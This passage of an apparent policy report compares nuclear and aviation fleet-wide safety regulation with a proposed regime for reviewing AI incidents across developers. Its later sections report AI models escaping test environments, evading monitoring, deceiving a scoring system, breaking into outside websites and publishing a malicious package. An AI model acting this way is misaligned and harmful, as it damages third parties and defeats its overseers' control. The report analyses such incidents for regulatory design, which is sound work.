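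The inspection found cracks in several nozzles, three of which were leaking. On March 6, as workers removed a repair machine from one of the leaking nozzles, it tipped over against the one next to it. The workers cleared away the boric acid around it and found a cavity the next day. Acid had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had given way, cooling water would have poured out, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

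The ranking correctly placed Davis-Besse, which had cracks, in the high group, and it did reasonably well elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International reported, before the Davis-Besse inspection, that of 13 units in the top groups (one more than GAO counted), four had cracks that their operators had repaired, seven had none and two had yet to be inspected. The NRC (2002) concluded that inspections had generally confirmed the order of the ranking, except that a plant 14.3 years from Oconee 3's condition had three cracked nozzles while some plants closer to that condition had none. Plants in the lowest group did no extra inspections, so the lack of reported cracks there is weaker evidence that the ranking was right.

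The cavity was a different problem. Plants and regulators had assumed that leaking coolant would flash into steam on the hot lid and leave dry boric acid, which hardly corrodes steel. The NRC did not ask directly in its 2001 bulletin whether the lid itself was corroding, but it did ask what the operator had found in inspections over the past four years and what had blocked the view of the bare metal. A full answer would have included the deposits that FirstEnergy had left on the lid through several refueling shutdowns.

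The NRC did not get a full answer. In a January 2006 agreement with the Department of Justice, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while trying to persuade the agency that the plant could safely run past December 31. An oath makes it possible to punish a false answer, but in this case the punishment came four years after the hole was discovered.

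GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant also knew about boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not realize what this could mean or fully pass it on. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions. The people who rebuilt OpenAI's package server in July 2026 missed warning signs in much the same way.

The review deserves some credit for the discovery of the hole. FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles because of the bulletin, repaired them because of the inspection, and found the hole because a nozzle fell over during the repair. The NRC had sent people to look closely at the right part of the right reactor, but it expected a different fault.

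The second round was much faster. The NRC sent all plants an information notice five days after the discovery and a new bulletin, 2002-01, after 11 days. Operators of pressurized-water reactors now had 15 days to reply. The questions were also broader. The NRC asked whether each plant's inspections could detect any kind of damage to the lid and whether the operator had found deposits that might cause it. Within 60 days, operators had to report on the rest of the system that holds the reactor's cooling water. The NRC issued another bulletin in August 2002 and, in February 2003, an order requiring more thorough inspections of the lid. GAO thought in 2004 that these measures made severe corrosion of a reactor lid unlikely for some time, but that a different kind of incident could still happen.

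### Should the NRC have allowed the delay?

The NRC's inspector general criticized the delay in December 2002. Meserve (2003), who chaired the Commission, reprints the findings and responds on its behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when they should have asked whether they had reasonable assurance of safety. The December 31 date had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it because five months was a practical amount of time for plants, and they later had trouble explaining why it was safer than January 1.

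Meserve replied that the bulletin had always allowed a later inspection if an operator could justify it. The staff had unanimously agreed that running until February 16 raised no significant safety concern, and the cracks turned out to be the type and size they had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by a hole that nobody had known about. The Commission accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's extra precautions.

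GAO criticized the NRC's process for deciding whether to shut a plant. The agency had no guidance for such decisions, so the staff borrowed guidance for amending licenses and did not always follow it. They took more than a year to give a rationale for their decision. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the underestimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdowns, saying it already had enough guidance.

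Meserve was right about the cracks, and the extra weeks can have added little to corrosion that had probably gone on for years. But his defense depends on FirstEnergy having supplied a proper justification, and the company's later admission makes that much harder to believe. GAO's criticism is stronger because it does not rely on hindsight. In the 28 years to 2004, the NRC had used an enforcement order to shut an operating plant only once, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom. An agency that uses its strongest power so rarely will probably have to improvise when it considers using it, unless it has already written down what would justify an extension.

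### An accident at a foreign operator

The NRC can also act on an accident outside its jurisdiction. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A year later, the NRC used 50.54(f) to require every US nuclear power plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, check its existing protections on site, and review its emergency staffing and communications. The same day, it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power and to install better instruments in their spent fuel pools.

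Few plants in the US faced a tsunami comparable to Fukushima's, but the NRC was worried because US plants also relied on old estimates of the worst flood or earthquake they would have to survive. An AI regulator could likewise use an incident abroad or at a company it did not license, such as the break-ins during the British institute's exercise. It would have no power over the institute, but it could ask its own licensees whether they depended on the same assumption.

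### The industry's own network

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Plants report their events to INPO, whose staff analyze the reports for problems that might recur elsewhere and send warnings and recommendations to all members. The NRC wrote to plants about using this program as early as 1982, in a letter that appears in NRC's *Generic Issues*. The clearinghouse screens INPO's event reports, among other sources.

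The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over a plant, but its members have strong reasons to follow its recommendations. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years and give it a rating, which INPO shares with the chief executives of the other utilities. A poor rating embarrasses a plant's executives in front of their peers and can raise what the plant pays the industry's mutual insurer. A utility that ignores INPO may also have to explain itself later to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close its plant. Above all, the utilities believe that another serious accident anywhere would hurt them all. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about them, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

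INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This presumably makes operators more candid, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO's pressure works.

Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. Irregular's warnings to its customers in July 2026 worked a little like an INPO notice, although they came from a supplier with a commercial interest. The main difference is that AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, while most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by describing a fault to one another. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need more pressure from a regulator.

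The NRC has sometimes let the industry take the lead. Travers reported that the agency dropped several proposed generic communications in the late 1990s after the industry came up with acceptable solutions. The Oconee case shows the limits of this approach. The industry built the ranking, but it also claimed that leaks would be visible on every reactor's lid, and the NRC told operators in the bulletin that the evidence for this was not good enough.

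### Losing track of the answers

The generic communications program is small. For fiscal year 2005, the NRC's reactor office budgeted $72,000 and 8.7 full-time staff for it and related compliance work. These figures exclude spending by other offices and what the plants spend on their responses.

The inspector general's 2005 audit found that central tracking ended when a document went out. After that, the manager responsible for each plant followed up however he or she preferred, using any of at least four databases. If senior officials wanted to know how plants had responded to a particular bulletin, someone had to collect the information from each manager. The agency had also declared its generic communications effective based on a sample too small to support the claim. The auditors attributed this partly to a preconception that the program worked.

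After September 11, 2001, NRC officials thought the normal process too slow and began sending plants "safeguards advisories" outside it. The auditors examined 65 security advisories and found that 40 went beyond giving information, for example by requesting action or appearing to impose requirements. The safeguards advisories had skipped the usual reviews. They also lacked a control number that federal law requires on requests for information, which gave plants a legal ground for ignoring them. In its 2009 directive, the NRC brought security advisories into the program, barred them from requiring anything, and called for an agency-wide tracking system. An AI regulator would also be tempted to skip steps in an emergency, and could end up sending requests that developers could legally ignore.

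Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, considers the program good for safety on the whole but objects that the overwhelming majority of its documents concern equipment and very few concern how people perform. Davis-Besse supports his objection, since the trouble there involved both cracked metal and years of people not following up on what they saw. A bulletin about a leaking part is easier to write than one about how people work, and the answers to it are easier to check.

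Old bulletins also matter to companies that had no plant when the NRC sent them. NRC's *Generic Issues*, from a draft guide for applicants, describes a proposed rule for anyone seeking a combined license to build and run a reactor. Applicants would have to show how their design took account of bulletins and generic letters issued up to six months before they applied. The final rule, adopted in 2007, refers more generally to insights from operating experience. To keep the work manageable, NRC staff reviewed the documents back to 1980 and marked those that applicants could skip, such as purely administrative letters and those about purchasing or maintenance. A similar rule for AI would require a company applying for its first license in 2030 to show how its test environments dealt with the faults found in 2026.

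## How aviation regulators order a fix across a whole fleet

The FAA can order repairs directly with an airworthiness directive, whereas the NRC can question every plant with a bulletin but needs a separate rule or order to require repairs. An airworthiness directive is a binding rule that requires everyone who operates a certain type of aircraft to inspect it, limit its use or fix it, even if they have never had trouble with theirs. In November 2025, four weeks after one flight briefly pitched down, the FAA and its European counterpart used such directives to bar thousands of Airbus jets from carrying passengers until mechanics had changed a computer.

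### The two findings

Under section 39.5 of its regulations, in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same type design probably have or will develop the same condition. A product is an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance (a piece of onboard equipment). The type design is the approved engineering definition that all aircraft, engines or propellers of one type must match.

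The FAA does not have to find the fault in a second aircraft before ordering a fix across the fleet. If the design is wrong, every aircraft built to it has the fault from the day of delivery. If a part cracks with age, the same part will probably crack in other aircraft that have flown as much. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* requires staff to use other means when only one aircraft has the problem, for example because of a botched repair.

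Once a directive is in force, an operator who has not complied commits a new violation with every flight. The directive covers an aircraft even if its owner has altered the part in question. If the alteration interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another solution, and must either propose one or show that the alteration has removed the danger.

The FAA also tells its staff not to drop a directive just because the manufacturer says everyone has already made the fix. Without the directive, the unsafe design would still be approved, and someone could later undo the fix. An AI regulator would hear similar assurances. Anthropic, for example, set new conditions for its outside testers in 2026, but no rule requires it to keep them.

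### From a report to a directive

Manufacturers must notify the FAA of failures, malfunctions and defects in their products, and airlines also file reports. An FAA engineer then looks for similar cases and works out how the fault might cause an accident. In a fictional example from the agency's risk handbook, a manufacturer reports smoke from an entertainment control unit above a cabin ceiling, and the engineer finds eight other short circuits in the same component. In the reported case, the failure had burned through a container meant to hold in a fire. That makes the other eight look like near misses, though they might have seemed harmless on their own.

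The engineer's risk estimate goes to a Corrective Action Review Board, the FAA body that decides whether the condition is unsafe and needs a directive. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer must then design the correction and build it into new aircraft. Operators are responsible for the aircraft they already have.

The FAA can issue a directive in three main ways, depending on how long it can afford to wait.

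| Type | When the FAA uses it | Public comment | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | The danger leaves time for comment | Before the final rule | All operators, after publication |
| Immediately adopted rule | The danger is too urgent for prior comment but can wait for publication | Afterwards | All operators, after publication |
| Emergency directive | The danger cannot wait for publication | Afterwards | Each owner or operator on receipt, and everyone else after publication |

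Most often, the FAA publishes a proposal, normally allows at least 30 days for comments, and considers them before it issues the final rule.

To skip public comment, the FAA must show good cause, usually that waiting would endanger people. Under the draft manual, the agency's own delay does not count as good cause, and staff may not artificially shorten a deadline to make a case look urgent. They must also justify each requirement separately. If repeated inspections would keep the aircraft safe for a while, the FAA can order them at once, but it must normally invite comments before it requires the permanent repair. This would be a sensible rule for an AI regulator too. The regulator might have grounds to halt a certain kind of test overnight, but it would hardly have grounds to rewrite every developer's test procedures without hearing from the developers.

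Each directive sets a deadline based on the danger and on practical matters such as spare parts and maintenance schedules. Anyone may propose a different method or deadline that provides an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. With these alternative methods of compliance, the FAA can write one requirement for aircraft that are no longer quite identical. Such alternatives would matter even more for AI developers, whose systems differ from the start.

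### Estimating the deaths a fault will cause

For airliners, the FAA puts a number on the risk. It set out its method in a 2011 handbook and had published a draft replacement for comment by March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives this formula for a fault that is equally likely at any age of the aircraft (the FAA writes Σ where N stands here):

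**Expected deaths = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs | Once per million flight hours |
| U | Flight hours per aircraft per day | 8 |
| T | Days over which the fleet will keep flying | 7,500 |
| N | Average number of aircraft in that period | 500 |
| CP | Probability that the fault leads to an accident | 1 in 100 |
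| FIR | Deaths per person on board in past accidents of that kind | 0.5 |
| EO | People on board | 160 |

In the example, the fleet's exposure is U × T × N, or 30 million flight hours. The fault will occur about 30 times in those hours and cause 0.3 accidents. An average accident kills 80 people, so the expected number of deaths is 24.

The FAA's guideline is three deaths over the remaining life of the fleet. For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out EO and uses a guideline of 0.02. It also compares the risk to an individual on board, F × CP × FIR, with a guideline of one in 10 million per flight hour. The invented fault's risk is one-twentieth of the individual guideline but eight times the fleet guideline. The risk to a passenger on any one flight is small, but the fleet will fly so many hours that the FAA would probably still require a fix.

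The same figures help set the deadline. While operators make the fix, the guideline is again three expected deaths, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. The example fleet would reach three expected deaths in about 940 days and one in about 310. If the individual risk exceeds one in 100,000 per flight hour, the aircraft should not carry airline passengers.

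None of these guidelines requires the FAA to act. The agency asks its engineers for their best estimate and tells them not to inflate it as a precaution, because exaggerated risks would draw staff away from real ones. If an input is very uncertain, they should repeat the calculation with a high and a low value. They should also check whether the formula would have predicted past accidents.

Part of this formula would carry over to AI. If a fault has never occurred, the FAA suggests estimating its rate by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown so far. At that rate, a fleet would have had an even chance of flying that long without a failure. By this rule, a developer that had searched 10,000 test runs and found no break-ins should assume a rate of about one in 14,400. That is higher than the rate Anthropic found in its own records, about one in 23,500, so a clean search of that size would not show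 that the developer was safer than Anthropic. The later terms of the formula are much harder to estimate for AI. The FAA can look up how many people usually die when landing gear collapses, but nobody has a comparable record of what happens after an AI model breaks into a company.

### The 737 MAX

In late October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Investigators suspected MCAS, an automated system that could push the nose down. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should counter it.

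In a risk analysis completed on December 3, FAA staff estimated that the flaw, if left uncorrected, would cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FlightGlobal reported the estimate after a House committee released the analysis a year later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing total deaths in MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

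At the December 2019 hearing, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds.

The estimate showed that the design needed correcting, since 15 crashes are far above a guideline of three deaths. It was much less useful for deciding that December whether the FAA could rely on pilots as a safeguard until Boeing had changed the software. That decision depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, which was a judgment about how people react in an emergency. If the true figure had been 90 in 100, ten times as many crews would have failed. The draft handbook now singles out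 human reliability as an input that engineers should vary.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet was probably too low, though an FAA spokesman argued that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The estimate covered the 4,800 aircraft that the FAA expected to fly over the whole program. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) mistakenly gave that figure as the number in service. If about 400 were flying that winter and each would last 35 years, the draft handbook's default, the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian accident. The FAA may still have been very unlucky.

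Even at face value, the estimate did not support a long wait. On the same assumptions, and with about 170 deaths per crash, expected deaths pass one after roughly two months. The draft handbook's guideline for preventing a second catastrophic accident is one expected death. The FAA could justify more time only if its directive had greatly reduced the risk, so its defense again depends on how well crews would react. This objection does not rely on hindsight, because the FAA had the estimate three months before the second crash.

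The FAA also lacked full information about the aircraft it had approved. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, the FAA group that evaluated pilot training did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and given it much more authority. Boeing had a financial reason to limit training, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous model. After a 2013 meeting, a Boeing employee wrote that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training work. Approving a common design lets a regulator compare aircraft against it, but does not guarantee that the right officials understand the design.

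The FAA also had few people who knew the risk method well. A National Academies committee learned that the agency had only one recognized expert in the method and recommended designating several within six months. In its *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the committee also recommended comparing the whole range of uncertainty with the guideline, because a single figure can look decisive even when the range crosses the guideline. For the MAX, even the low end of any reasonable range would presumably have required a redesign, so a range would have been more useful for deciding whether to let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

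### The A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The descent lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

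JetBlue traced the problem to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which control pitch and roll, and replaced it. Airbus then identified a weakness in computers of that model running software version L104. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), Airbus said that solar flares could trigger the fault. In the worst case, the aircraft could pitch hard enough to exceed its structural limits.

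Airbus alerted operators on November 28. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is responsible for Airbus designs, and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft might be affected and reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

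The fix was fast because most of it already existed. On newer aircraft, mechanics essentially reversed a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Frontier told Daleo, in *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, that it modified 144 aircraft over the weekend and that the work caused no cancellations. But JetBlue planned to cancel 20 flights on the Monday, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates until December 8, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

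The figure of 6,000 is worldwide. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the directive covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. Labor would take three hours, or $255, per aircraft, and the agency had no reliable figure for parts. The other 1,450 or so aircraft needed no repair, but the directive barred their operators from changing them into the affected configuration. An AI regulator could likewise forbid developers that do not have a fault to adopt the faulty arrangement, which would cost them very little.

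The regulators acted before anyone had proved what caused the incident. In their November directives, they described a malfunction of the computer only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on July 8 to replace the emergency version, still uses that wording more than eight months after the flight. In the new directive, EASA kept the original requirement, clarified which computers it covered and accepted more replacements. It also invited reports of similar faults in parts that the directive did not cover.

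The regulators were probably right not to wait for proof. The worst case was the loss of an aircraft, the labor was cheap, and airlines could return to software they had used before. The FAA gave no estimate of expected deaths when it published its reasons. For the MAX, it had an alarming estimate but no finished software fix, so the only sure protection was to ground the aircraft. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence of the regulators' courage than it first appears, because it is much easier to act on thin evidence when the fix takes an afternoon.

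Developers may not be able to revert so easily, because an earlier AI model is not necessarily safer. In Anthropic's replays, the older Opus 4.7 held back far less often than the newer Mythos 5.1. Returning to an earlier test setup would be more promising, provided it did not have the same open internet connection.

### AI models have no common type design

In its A320 directive, the FAA determined in one sentence that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type design. One sentence was enough because Airbus had built the aircraft to an approved design and knew which ones had the affected computer and software. The FAA can apply the same reasoning to closely related designs, as it did in November 2025 when it extended its grounding of the MD-11 to the older DC-10.

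A regulator could use the same reasoning for one developer's model. All copies of a model have the same weights, so they are more alike than any two airliners, and an order could cover every copy wherever customers use it. The reasoning does not extend from one developer to another. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, no regulator has approved a design that both must match, and neither company has an engineering definition that shows how its model will behave. A fault in one company's model may be a good reason to ask about the other's, but a regulator would need some substitute for the type design before presuming that both models had the fault.

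Aviation has a procedure for faults that cross designs. If an appliance itself is unsafe, the FAA issues the directive against the appliance, whichever types of aircraft carry it. If the danger comes from how the appliance was installed in a particular aircraft, the directive covers that aircraft instead. An AI regulator could treat the flawed package server in OpenAI's test system, or the test environments that Irregular supplied to several developers, as an appliance. It could not do the same when a model attacks a target it has identified as real, because each developer's training produced that behavior separately.

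## Which incidents should start a review

After an incident at one developer, a regulator has good reason to examine the others if there is a fair chance that they share the fault behind it and the fault is dangerous enough to justify a review. Nobody knows either of these things on the day of the incident, so a licensing law would have to name some kind of event as a proxy for them. The simplest choice, any incident at all, would produce more reports than the regulator could handle.

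### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of model behavior that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Models had bypassed guardrails, set up message boards, escaped from test environments and tried to avoid monitoring. The count included failed attempts, and most cases were not known to have caused harm. Sources expected the total to grow.

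Some of the cases came from tests that developers designed to provoke misbehavior. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had built the task so that the model could not complete it any other way. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces a large count. At 1.5%, 500,000 runs would include 7,500 attempted escapes.

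Following up on every incident would take a great deal of work. If a regulator wrote to four other developers after each of 20,000 incidents, and each reply took 140 hours, as the NRC estimated for its 2001 bulletin on cracks, the developers would spend 11.2 million hours replying. That is a year's work for about 5,600 people, and most of it would concern incidents that hurt nobody.

But some cases were serious. Mills lists several that had become public within a few days: OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to break into other sites, including some run by the US government. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. A trigger has to distinguish cases like these from thousands of harmless ones.

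To reduce the number of incidents that count, a review rule could exclude what happens in a test, but only if the test was designed to elicit it. One clause of California's AI safety law, SB 53, does this for deception by a model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would exclude everything that happens in a test, and would therefore miss every break-in during Irregular's tests. Under the narrower exclusion, an escape during a test would count unless the developer was testing whether the model would escape. An escape that reaches somebody else's computers should count even then.

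### Weighing the cost of a review

Suppose developer A has had an incident and the regulator is considering whether to examine developer B. A simple rule is to go ahead if

**chance that B shares the fault × harm if nobody corrects it × chance that the review prevents the harm > cost of the review**

The harm is an average that allows for the chance that the fault never causes trouble. The cost includes B's expenses as well as the regulator's. The figures below are invented.

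| | Inquiry | Suspension of B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B shares the fault | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harm if nobody corrects it | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance that the measure prevents the harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected benefit | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cost | $20 million | $300 million |
| Justified? | Yes | No |

The suspension is certain to prevent the harm, but it isn't justified because B probably doesn't have the fault. The chance that B shares the fault would have to be above 60% to justify the suspension, but only above 8% to justify the inquiry.

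The regulator can also start with an inquiry and suspend B only if it finds the fault. Suppose the $20 million inquiry always reveals whether B has the fault. In the 20% of cases where it does, a suspension prevents $500 million of harm at a cost of $300 million, a gain of $200 million. Across all cases, the average gain is $40 million, twice the cost of the inquiry. Suspending B immediately would lose $200 million on average. This is a good argument for starting reviews on fairly weak evidence, as long as each review begins with an inquiry.

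The rule treats a near-certain loss of about $500 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, though many people would pay more to avoid the second. B pays for most of the review while strangers would suffer most of the harm, and the rule doesn't account for whether it is fair to burden a company that has done nothing wrong. It also leaves out what the regulator learns by comparing answers from several developers, and the possibility that reviews make developers less willing to report incidents.

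The bigger difficulty is that an AI regulator would have to guess the inputs. It would have very little evidence for estimating the chance that B shares A's fault, and an official who had already decided on a review could easily find a number to support it. The rule is more useful for choosing a trigger in advance than for deciding individual cases.

### Five possible triggers

Lawmakers could start a review after serious harm, a near miss that could have been serious, an event that undermines a safety case, or a second similar event at another developer. They could also start one whenever an incident's cause remains unexplained. The incidents of July 2026 provide a rough test of each trigger.

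| Trigger | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Would it fire too often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm above a high threshold | No | No | No, hardly ever |
| Near miss with high potential harm | Yes | Yes for the malicious package, debatable for the rest | Depends on who judges the potential |
| Event that weakens a safety case | Only if the case covers testing | Only if the case covers testing | Yes, unless a claim must fail outright |
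| Second similar event elsewhere | Not by itself | Yes, from July 24 at the earliest | No |
| Unexplained cause | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only until July 30 | Yes, if it is the only condition |

A harm threshold is the easiest of these to apply and the hardest to dispute. But it measures the damage already done at one developer, while the decision to review the others depends on the damage that could still happen there. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse injured nobody, so a harm threshold would not have triggered the alert that the NRC sent to every plant within five days.

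Near misses are much more informative. In one clear example, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. A security company's scanner downloaded it, but many other computers could have done so too. Anthropic considers the model's behavior there the most worrying of the cases it investigated.

Other cases are harder to judge. The NRC screens events partly by the calculated chance that they would have damaged a reactor core, but nobody can calculate this kind of risk for an AI agent that gets onto the internet. A regulator that heard in May how OpenAI's agents were using the package server might have recognized a near miss with high potential harm, but the OpenAI staff who dealt with the server's outage in July did not. This trigger therefore depends on competent people reading reports of small events.

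*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the closest thing to a trigger for an industry-wide review. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the system does not pose a serious threat through means such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then investigate the cause, with extensive access to the system, and require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

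The definition can catch an event before anyone is hurt. Ortega argues that incident rules in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms also include near misses or early signs of harm. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that a definition can be too complicated, as well as too narrow or too wide, and that a complicated one gives attackers time while a company works out whether an event qualifies.

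The proposal covers only systems that a developer has released to the public, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Ortega notes that developers could also write safety cases for internal use, and after July there seems little reason not to. A safety case for testing would probably have claimed that models could not get out of the evaluation environment, and one break-in would have refuted that claim.

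Developers would also write the claims that determine what they must report. A developer that claims to use "appropriate isolation" will hardly ever be as visibly wrong as one that claims "no model can reach the internet from our test machines" can be. Almost any bad result weakens some claim a little, so many of the tens of thousands of cases might qualify. A weakened claim seems a reasonable threshold for a report to the regulator, but a better threshold for a review of the whole industry would be that a claim has failed and other developers rely on the same claim.

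Waiting for a second event at another developer would avoid most false alarms. One break-in may be due to one company's carelessness, but two in the same month at separate companies suggest something in common. The wait may be long, though, if the regulator doesn't ask anyone to look for a second event. In 1992, the NRC acted within a day of hearing about a second detached radioactive source, but a patient had already died. In July 2026, the second event came to light only because Anthropic chose to search its records, although such break-ins had been happening since at least January.

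When the cause of an incident is unexplained, a regulator has reason to question other developers, because nobody can yet rule out the same problem at their companies. But it is hard to decide when a cause counts as explained. Anthropic's explanation of July 30 might have satisfied a regulator, but the company revised it in September to include two faults in its models' behavior. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults when it released earlier models. But it also says that lasting progress depends on understanding how such faults arise, and its research on that is at an early stage. If an explanation requires that understanding, the cause was still unexplained after two months of work, but accepting a plausible account from the developer instead would make a review too easy to avoid.

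These triggers would work better together. A regulator could collect short reports of every case in which a model got past a control that the test was not meant to challenge. It would then write to other developers only if the event could have caused serious harm, it refuted a claim that other developers also rely on, something similar had happened elsewhere, or no outsider had confirmed the cause within, say, 30 days. The Hugging Face incident would have met the first condition on the day OpenAI disclosed it. Most of the tens of thousands of cases would have met none of the conditions except possibly the last, so the regulator would have to limit that one to events that reached real systems.

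### What regulators would hear about

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first two are deaths or injuries resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights or from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

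Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, so only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. The agents had joined the attack to trick a scoring system, which is a form of deception. But California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the best-known AI safety failure of the year to the state where it has its headquarters.

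New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, for the same reasons.

The European Union's rules cover more kinds of incident. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The cybersecurity category broadens the coverage most, because a breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt.

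| Law or code | Deadline for reporting | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | OpenAI notified EU authorities |

Even in Europe, the information might have stopped with the authorities. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The AI Act does let the European Commission request information from any provider of a general-purpose model to check its compliance with the act, which is a little like the NRC's power to question every plant. The Commission could presumably use this power after an incident at a competitor, but there is no rule for when it should.

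Congress had not filled the gap by early December. Neither the FRONTIER Act, with its 72-hour reporting duty, nor any of the other federal bills had become law. Companies' own arrangements were not a good substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The company had only promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones.

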